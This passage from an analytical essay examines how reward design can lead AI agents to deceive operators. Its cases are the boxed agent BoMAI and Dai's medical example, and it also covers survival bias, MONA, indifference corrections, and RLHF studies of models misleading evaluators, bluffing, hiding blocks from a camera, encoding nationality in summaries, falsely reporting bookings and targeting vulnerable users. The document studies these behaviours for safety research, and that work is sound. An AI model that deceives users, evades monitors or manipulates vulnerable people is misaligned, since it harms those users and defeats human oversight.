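An agent that has not yet learned this rule expects the operator's scores to continue whether or not the door opens. An immediate "yes" is then worth 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, and the agent has nothing to gain from delay. Once it learns the rule, the same answer is worth only 1.36. This drop would probably be sudden, because BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model rather than averaging over several. Its advice could therefore change from one episode to the next even though its medical knowledge had not.

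The human mentor would not correct this. An honest mentor says "yes" at once and earns an expected reward of 1.36, and BoMAI observes that the rewards stop when the operator leaves. The theorem about ability guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually match the mentor's reward. An agent that delays the answer earns 8.2, well above the mentor's reward, even though the mentor gave better medical advice.

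The extended journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the early-exit rule. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter thank Dai for his feedback, but their discussion of task completion still leaves out his example.

### Agents that avoid the end of an episode

Researchers had already found the same incentive in much simpler systems. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. A second program, the discriminator, tries to tell the learner's actions from the expert's. The learner gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its actions as more like the expert's.

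If *D* is the probability the discriminator assigns to an action being the expert's, one common formula for the reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative. After the episode ends, the learner gets 0, often because the programmers never considered what reward the ending should give. The learner therefore earns reward for every extra step, however badly it performs the task.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has a start, a middle point and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The learner can also turn back at the middle. In their example, the step from start to middle earns about 0.30, the step to the goal about 0.48, and turning back almost 0. Each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. These figures give:

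- straight to the goal: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77
- one loop, then the goal: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

A learner that went back and forth forever would collect about 15.1. It would never complete the task, but each time it left the start it would get the reward for copying the expert's first move.

In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues gave the learner nothing to copy by using an untrained discriminator. It output 0.5 for every action, so each step earned the same positive reward. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because it had to avoid falling over to keep the episode going. But the positive reward hindered learning in tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly. Without a correction for the end of the episode, the arm completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations.

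If every step has a negative reward and ending the episode is worth 0, the bias reverses and the learner tries to finish early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong an episode survival bias and the tendency to cut it short termination bias. BoMAI's rewards range from 0 to 1, and it gets 0 for each step left after an early exit, so it meets the conditions for survival bias.

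These papers show that ordinary learning algorithms acquire the habit from how the rewards add up, without any understanding of doors or operators. Kostrikov and colleagues note that researchers had described such looping as early as 1999. The papers do not study question answering, however, and their learners do not deceive anyone.

A newer experiment comes closer to Dai's example because the agent hides something that would end the episode. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) placed an agent on a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent gets 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the designers expect the agent to score once. An agent that plans far enough ahead pushes one block in front of the camera, then puts both blocks in the hole. Even if this takes 20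 extra steps, the agent loses 0.2 and gains 1.

The camera plays the same role as the sick operator, who would also end the episode if they had the relevant information. The experiment is very simple, and the agent calculated its best plan for a tiny world instead of reasoning in words. But the designers did not have to suggest concealment, which followed from a reward that continued only as long as the camera detected nothing.

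### One answer at a time

If the agent maximizes only the score for its present answer, it loses nothing by ending the episode. In the symptoms example, a true "yes" then earns 1, another question earns 0.8 and a false "no" earns 0.8*q*, so the agent tells the truth at once. At each step, BoMAI prints its text before the operator types, so in practice the operator would have to ask the question at an earlier step and get the answer at the last one.

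This prevents the agent from asking follow-up questions. Someone who types "chest pain" may have a pulled muscle or a heart attack, and a good adviser would want to know more before answering. The operator could start a new episode for each exchange, but the agent would then ask a question only if the question itself was likely to get a high score.

Farquhar and colleagues have a method for longer tasks that keeps this short horizon. Its name, MONA, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest value of:

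reward now + expected rewards at later steps

A learner trained with MONA chooses the action with the highest value of:

reward now + the overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An operator who thinks a question about the pain will help with the diagnosis can therefore reward it immediately. The agent has no reason to ask it just to fill another step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, including whether the operator is still in the room at the next step.

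MONA prevented the trick with the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA and the same step-by-step rewards, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. When the researchers calculated the approval for a summary by having a frozen copy of the model decide, the trained model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. The frozen copy could then use the nationality in its decision, which the rules forbade.

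A similar mistake would be to define the approval for an answer as the reward that a frozen copy of BoMAI would collect in the rest of the episode. This would bring back the problem in Dai's example. The copy would collect nothing after the operator left the room, so a true "yes" would again be worth 1.36. To avoid this, the operator has to approve of "yes" because it seems good for their health, without counting the conversation they will miss.

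MONA does not help with a single answer that the operator wrongly prefers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. They say that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. A MONA agent, too, would give the frightened operator the reassuring "no" they prefer.

MONA also limits what the agent can learn. An agent that knows more medicine than the operator may see that an odd question would distinguish two diseases, but it will learn to ask that question only if the operator sees the point. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time,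 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### One score for the whole conversation

The operator could instead give a single score for the whole conversation. They would type it at the last step, or just before pressing the button if they left early. A true "yes" would then earn 1 whether it came after one step or ten. The agent could still ask useful questions, but asking more of them would not raise its score.

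This doesn't give the agent a reason to hurry, because telling the truth at once is worth the same as telling it at the tenth step, and Cohen and colleagues let BoMAI break such ties arbitrarily. A small risk of losing the score would make the agent prefer to tell the truth at once. If there was a 1% chance after each question that the operator would leave without typing anything, a "yes" after nine questions would be worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, compared with 1 for an immediate answer.

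But a person who has just learned that they may be having a heart attack could also forget to type a score. If this happened 30% of the time, a true "yes" would be worth 0.7. A false "no" would be worth 0.8*q*, so the false answer would be worth more whenever *q* exceeded 0.875. The designers could lock the door until the operator entered a score, but that would be a bad idea in an emergency. They could also have the computer enter the score, but then they would have to decide what score to give an early exit.

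Averaging the scores over the steps that the operator completed has a similar effect. A "yes" followed by an immediate exit averages 1, while nine questions and then a "yes" average 0.82, so the agent tells a sick operator the truth at once. But it also gains an incentive to tell a healthy operator that they are ill, because this ends the conversation on a score of 1 instead of letting it continue at 0.8.

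A single score also lets the agent plan the whole conversation around it. The agent could spend nine steps winning the operator's trust, then use the tenth to give an answer the operator would otherwise have doubted. MONA would score each step separately, so the agent would have no incentive to use one step to make a later one more effective.

### Paying for the lost steps

An exit reward leaves the step-by-step rewards in place and makes up for the ones the agent loses. When the operator presses the button, the computer gives the agent a fixed reward, here 0.8, for each remaining step before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can change this reward, so the agent still has no reason to interfere there.

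With this reward for lost steps, an immediate "yes" earns 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 whether or not the operator leaves. A false "no" earns 8 if the operator believes it. If they don't believe it and leave, it earns 0 for the answer and 7.2 for the lost steps. If *q* is the probability that the operator believes it, its expected value is 7.2 + 0.8*q*, which is always less than 8.2, so the agent no longer has a reason to lie to the sick operator.

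The agent also has no reason to answer quickly, because asking nine questions before saying "yes" is worth 8.2 too. Raising the reward for each step in an empty room slightly, to 0.81, would make the immediate answer worth 8.29. But an empty room would then be worth more to the agent than an ordinary conversation, which would give it a reason to get rid of every operator.

Even a payment of 0.8 gives the agent a reason to lie to a healthy operator. The honest answer, "no", earns 0.8 at each of the ten steps, for a total of 8.0. A false alarm earns 1 if the operator believes it, plus 7.2 for the steps they miss, for a total of 8.2. The agent therefore says "yes" to healthy and sick operators alike, and the operator learns nothing from its answer. Without the payment, an immediate false alarm would have been worth only 1.36. Paying nothing for missed steps gave the agent a reason to keep sick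 operators inside, but it also discouraged the agent from sending healthy ones out, at least until the last step.

The agent gains from the false alarm because a "yes" that the operator believes scores 0.2 more than an ordinary answer. If it also scored 0.8, honesty would be worth 8.0 in both cases, and no lie would be worth more. This would remove the incentive to lie if operators followed the rule, but people may well give a higher score to an answer they think has saved their life.

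The exit reward also reduces how much the agent loses if it is caught lying. Suppose the operator asks about something else, and the agent can choose between a true answer that earns 0.8 and an impressive falsehood that earns 1 if the operator believes it. If the operator doesn't believe it, they type 0 and leave. Without an exit reward, the agent would then lose the rewards from the rest of the episode, so the falsehood has the higher expected reward only if the operator has more than a 97.6% chance of believing it. With the exit reward, that threshold falls to 80%.

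### Matching the payment to what the agent loses

A fixed reward for ending early is right only if it equals what the agent expects to earn by staying. If a bored operator gives 0.6 per step, a complete episode is worth 6.0. If that operator leaves after the first answer, the agent gets 0.6 plus the fixed 7.2, or 7.8, so it does best by driving the operator away. If a generous operator gives 0.9 per step, asking nine questions before saying "yes" is worth 9.1 and saying it at once is worth about 8.2, so the agent again has a reason to delay.

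Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a payment that adjusts to the situation. They consider an agent that pursues one reward, *R*, until a certain time and then has to pursue another, *R*′. At the change, it gets a corrective reward:

*C* = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*R*′)

*V*\*(*R*) is the most the agent could have expected to earn from then on under the old reward, and *V*(*R*′) is what it expects to earn under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, until the change, such an agent acts exactly as if it were always going to pursue *R*. It gains nothing by preventing the change or preparing for it.

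They do not discuss BoMAI, but the formula can be applied to it. *R* would be the operator's scores if the door stayed shut, and *R*′ would be the zeros after an exit. After an immediate "yes", the agent would get 5.4 for the nine lost steps with the bored operator, 7.2 with the ordinary operator and 8.1 with the generous operator. The exit itself would then neither help nor hurt the agent.

Several problems remain before this formula could set the reward for an exit. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof covers a change at a fixed time, but the time of an exit depends on what the agent says. They also assume that the agent knows how its world works, and they warn that if its estimate is wrong, the calculation must use that same estimate. The designers would therefore have to base BoMAI's exit reward on its own forecast of the operator's scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction is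 not stable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest changing the formula slightly to give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

Even a perfect correction would only make the agent indifferent to whether the operator leaves, so it would have no reason either to keep a sick operator inside or to send them to hospital. Its answer would depend on the score alone. If "yes" scored higher, the agent would still have an incentive to give that answer to healthy operators and frighten them.

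### Paying only when the operator should leave

The false alarm is an example of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call rigging. An event is riggable if the agent's actions can change its probability. In their example, a robot at the entrance to a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward for serving people who have wristbands. Half of the visitors are adults, and a human checks only 1% of them. The robot gives everyone a wristband because its expected reward is then 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

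A fixed exit payment rewards the agent when the operator leaves, and the agent can make the operator leave by telling them they are ill. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a theorem under which a fixed reward for an event makes an agent behave as if the event could never happen, but it applies only to events that the agent cannot influence. The theorem might cover a departure caused by a random fire alarm, but not one caused by the agent's advice.

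One of their remedies makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. The robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. It can no longer gain by handing out extra wristbands, and it serves only the people it believes to be adults. It never has to actually check everyone's card, which would annoy the visitors.

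In the symptoms example, the default policy could be a competent doctor's advice. The agent would get 0.8 per lost step only if the doctor would also have sent the operator out. Telling a sick operator the truth would be worth 8.2, as before. An immediate false alarm to a healthy operator would be worth 1 + 0.05 × 7.2 = 1.36, much less than the 8.0 for honesty. A false alarm at the last step would still earn 8.2, because no steps would be lost and the operator would still give it 1.

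Kostrikov and colleagues correct survival bias in a related way. Their program learns what the end of an episode is worth by comparing the learner's endings with the expert's. If the expert finishes the task quickly, finishing becomes valuable. In their robot-arm experiments, this let the learner copy demonstrations it had previously failed to learn from. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes the same correction and notes that it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires programmers to add end states.

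*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* identifies a weakness that matters more here. The correction doesn't distinguish endings that complete the task from endings that don't. The episode ends with an open door whether someone leaves because of a real emergency or a false alarm. A reward function learned from doctors who were right to send people out could therefore reward the agent for sending out people who were well.

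Someone has to know whether the operator is ill to tell the two kinds of exit apart. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method gets the equivalent information from the agent's own model of the world, which gives a probability that the visitor is an adult. BoMAI's model might contain something similar about the operator's health, but Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a black box because it need not represent the world in a way people would recognise. If designers could read the operator's health from the model, they could show it on the screen without asking the agent to choose an answer.

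## An experiment with language models trained on human ratings

BoMAI has not been built, so nobody can count how often it would fool its operator. But developers commonly train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on people's opinions of their answers.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lang and colleagues studied in theory. It starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. Asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train another program, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. A penalty usually discourages large departures from the original model. The scores in this last stage come from the reward model, which may have learned people's mistakes along with their good judgment.

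In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are small and old by current standards.

### Stories and programs

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 3,700 words. It chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer.

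Wen and colleagues trained the model on this task with two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two language models and pick the better reply.

In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, 34 per problem on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for this task, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot study, typically by writing two or three simple tests. A program that passed the two easiest official tests received a reward of 1, and any other program received 0. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of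 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

After training, 35 experienced readers hired by Wen and colleagues, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading task. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage available. Reading the whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dismissed applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model. They paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

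### What the evaluators accepted

The results cover 250 questions for each task:

| | Change in answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

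The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues report that with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing between two options would achieve. The evaluators nevertheless accepted more of the answers. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts came to be correct less than half the time. Their verdicts had not been very reliable to begin with, which suggests that three minutes was too short for much checking.

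The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version of the experiment, so the result wasn't produced by a few gullible people. Evaluators also put in no less effort. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, evaluators became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence. The programmers were more cautious and more often rated their confidence in a wrong program at 75%.

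### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about academic publishing, the trained version supported the wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. On another question, about whether the beings in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens, both versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator saw that the original version's quotation didn't support its claim, but accepted the trained version's selection.

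The original model also contradicted itself more often, sometimes arguing for one option and then choosing the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, and its errors were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause and effect.

The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that might fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines. Its incorrect programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could not follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

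### A rerun with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post for the ICLR machine-learning conference that examined the code behind the experiment. When they reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, they at first got the same pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the model chose B in 88.5% of cases.

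The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used a stronger language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. In 86–88% of cases it was not, so the model in training had to guess most of the time.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission of the passage. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why people found the programs hard to read.

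They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which could handle the longer texts, and asked it to reason before choosing an answer. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, so the original effect did not appear in the one version they corrected.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problems back while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, even with the text still missing, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference. This comparison therefore doesn't support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result.

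The rerun had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. A more accurate model could mislead people less often overall even if they accepted a larger share of its mistakes. If half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 46.7% of those, as they did before training, they are misled about 23% of the time. If only 28% are wrong but people accept 70.2% of those, they are misled about 20% of the time. The overall rate would improve slightly even though the mistakes had become much harder to spot.

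Chandna and colleagues did not test the task-specific reward or a corrected version of the programming task. Each of their runs needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they question whether this experiment shows how often that happens under ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues raised the problems with Wen and colleagues, who replied that the flawed judge was part of the design. They said that real evaluators often have too little time or information to check everything, and that judges in earlier research had not read the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those earlier judges had other help. They also thought any competent developer would try to avoid training on questions the model couldn't answer.

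The reply is a weak defence of the claim to have studied standard practice, because the main text presents the method as an ordinary RLHF pipeline and never mentions the cuts. It is more convincing when applied to the sealed room, where the cancer researcher also has to score claims without the facts that would settle them. But BoMAI might know that its proposed treatment doesn't work, whereas the reading model usually had no way to know which answer was right, so it mostly learned to bluff.

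This may also explain why Wen and colleagues had little success with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad output. The technique had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. If a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, its internal activity may contain no sign of error for a probe to find.

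*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about sudden changes in trained models' behaviour, cites the original result without these qualifications. It treats the rise in approval and the fall in accuracy as evidence that RLHF can make a model jump to a persuasive style that a flawed reward favours. That explanation might be right in some cases, but the rerun makes this experiment poor support for it.

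*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also found no general increase in a different kind of dishonesty, "faking", where a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. It compared six newer published models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, some trained only to imitate good answers and others also trained on preferences. The models trained only to imitate faked slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and faking a harmful answer is quite different from persuading someone that a wrong answer is right.

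### When the model has the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a test in which the model often had the relevant information. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard for whether they are true.

Their main experiment put an AI assistant in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of product details. For the cheapest product, Liang and colleagues changed the table so that it said the feature was present, said it was absent or left it out. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant said about the feature. The figures for Llama 3 show how often it claimed the feature was present:

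| What the assistant's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row resembles the reading task, since the assistant had to admit ignorance or bluff. Ignorance can't explain the false claims in the last row, because the assistant had been told that the feature was missing. After training, it still said in about two-thirds of cases that the product had it. Customers couldn't see for themselves whether the feature was there, so a false claim could satisfy them as well as a true one.

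Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the model's claims still depended on what it believed. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, *p*. They recorded its actual claim, *y*, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is:

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. Suppose a model gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having 5G. If it says that only the first two have it, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims 5G for the third phone, the index rises to about 0.35. Reversing all four of the original claims would also give an index of 0.01, because the statements would still depend closely on the model's beliefs. The index therefore measures indifference to truth, and the sign of *r* is needed to distinguish an honest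 model from a consistent liar.

After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The model's multiple-choice answers changed much less than its claims, and Liang and colleagues concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth without becoming much more confused about it. This conclusion assumes that a multiple-choice probability represents a belief, which is convenient but not obviously true.

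Before RLHF, unsupported claims and paltering (saying something literally true in order to mislead) reduced the benefit customers got from their purchases by similar amounts. After RLHF, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. This finding is less certain than the figures for false claims because people barely agreed on which answers belonged to each category. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about chance level.

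Misleading language also increased much less outside the shop. In a wider set of 2,400 scenarios with different AI assistants, each of the four kinds became about 8–10% more common, compared with about 27–58% in the shop. The models were again small, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models behave like this.

### Incentive or correlation

In both experiments the researchers compared the same model before and after training. This is better evidence than a correlation across different companies' models, which may differ in many other ways. Even so, the training might have made arguments more convincing for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes.

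Wen and colleagues checked this by repeating their training with correctness as the reward. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the original rewards. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward caused the change, since the learning method was the same.

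The comparison is cleaner for programming than for reading. In the reading task, the new reward also stopped counting the quality of the argument, so the model was no longer rewarded for writing persuasively at all. Its explanations were often so poor that evaluators marked themselves unsure. The programming task had no arguments to score, and the only intended change to its reward was using the full set of tests instead of two easy ones.

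The effect of the reward can also be worked out mathematically. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how training changes the share of answers with some unwanted property, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If *p* is that share before training, ideal RLHF changes it by:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

*m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) over the answers with the unwanted property, where *r* is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. *m*₀ is the same average over the other answers, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Training makes the property more common exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If the property never appears in the original model's answers, *p* is 0 and training cannot increase it.

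For example, suppose 20% of answers agree with a user's false belief and get a reward of 1, while the other 80% correct the user and get 0. At β = 1, the average weights are 2.72 and 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises to about 40%. At β = 3, it reaches 83%.

A judge who gives corrections a higher reward on average can still train the model to agree more often. Suppose instead that every correction earns 1, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5% are so persuasive that they earn 4. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.2. Light training with β = 0.5 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 17%. Harder training with β = 2 raises it to about 84%, because the few very persuasive answers dominate. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement, and would then make the model worse by training it harder. This is the blind-spot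 problem from the cancer example, but here it arises without any planning by the model.

Shapira and colleagues also found in computational experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their result shows how a reward can select for misleading answers, but it assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, which real algorithms only approximate.

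Both experiments therefore give evidence of an incentive, in the sense that the reward favours certain wrong answers and training makes them more common. Wen and colleagues show this mainly for cases where both the judge and the model lacked information, and Liang and colleagues show it for a model that had the information. Neither experiment shows a model working out that a lie would score better and choosing it for that reason. A model can learn to invent statistics simply because earlier answers with invented statistics scored well.

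### Compared with the sealed room

Like BoMAI's operator, the evaluators have limited time and knowledge. The reward also comes before anyone acts on the answer and finds out whether it was true. In the shop, a false claim about 5G can get full marks before the customer tries to use the phone. These same conditions lead to the judge error in the cancer example.

But the reward model does not change during training, while BoMAI's operator can learn between episodes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, no evaluator saw the same question twice, so it doesn't test Cohen's hope that experience would make the operator better at rejecting bad arguments. Nor does it test Dai's fear that a capable agent would keep finding new weaknesses. BoMAI considers every possible text, whereas a language model in training learns from answers it already has some chance of writing, and the usual penalty keeps it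 fairly close to the original model. The language model might therefore miss a very effective lie that BoMAI would find.

The experiments also don't test the other half of Dai's objection. In the reading and programming tasks, the model gives one answer and gets one score, so it loses no reward when the evaluator moves on. The same is true of BoMAI in a one-step episode. Testing the medical example would require a longer conversation, with a reward for each step and a true answer that makes the person leave.

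## Chatbots and the end of the conversation

In Dai's symptoms example, the agent can fool its operator and stops receiving reward when the operator leaves. Public chatbots could face both conditions. Their users often can't check an answer, and a company that sells advertising or subscriptions may earn more when people keep talking. Most of the evidence concerns one condition at a time.

### Training on a thumbs-up

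ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost the developer nothing and, like BoMAI's reward, come from the person who asked the question. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from such ratings. Other language models played the users, rating the replies and writing any follow-up messages. The model in training was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in almost every case. Each round of training used ratings of the model's latest replies.

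In one of the four settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model came to agree with even extreme views, also within a few rounds.

In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Part of its reward therefore depended on what the user did in the outside world before the conversation ended, which BoMAI's door is meant to rule out. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

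The fourth setting comes closest to the symptoms example. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. The model learned three ways to avoid admitting it:

- saying that the booking had succeeded
- casting doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York
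- carrying on as if nothing had happened and asking for more details

The last of these looks like BoMAI's questions about where the pain is, but BoMAI asks its questions to fill the remaining steps, whereas the booking model was avoiding a bad rating. The booking model's conversations had only two exchanges, so it had little to gain from making them longer, and the experiment demonstrates judge error instead.

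### Finding the users who reward it

Real users would not all reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and to give harmful advice mainly to them. This information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such an obvious clue.

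Some illustrative figures show why training favours this. Suppose sensible users give good advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% give them 20% and 90%. The average approval is then:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788
- harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- harmful advice for the vulnerable only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

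Targeting raises the average score by 1.4 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a slightly more popular chatbot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored the same on these tests as the original.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy used a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. Dai had similarly feared that each time operators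 blocked one weakness, BoMAI would find another.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often supported deceiving the user for that supposed benefit. This might be evidence of deliberate manipulation, though Williams and colleagues don't treat it as proof, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

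### How far the simulation carries over

The same harms appeared in several models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters. The greater uncertainty is about the users, because Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with real people. They cited Wen and colleagues for human evidence, but the later rerun has weakened that evidence. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied language models that compete for audiences, but those audiences were also simulated.

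*PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users over several turns of conversation with a model. With real users, flattery by the user and by the model reinforced each other. Simulated users were more flattering than the model from the start, and when they became even more flattering, the model became less so. A simulation could therefore miss the way flattery gradually escalates in a long conversation with a real person.

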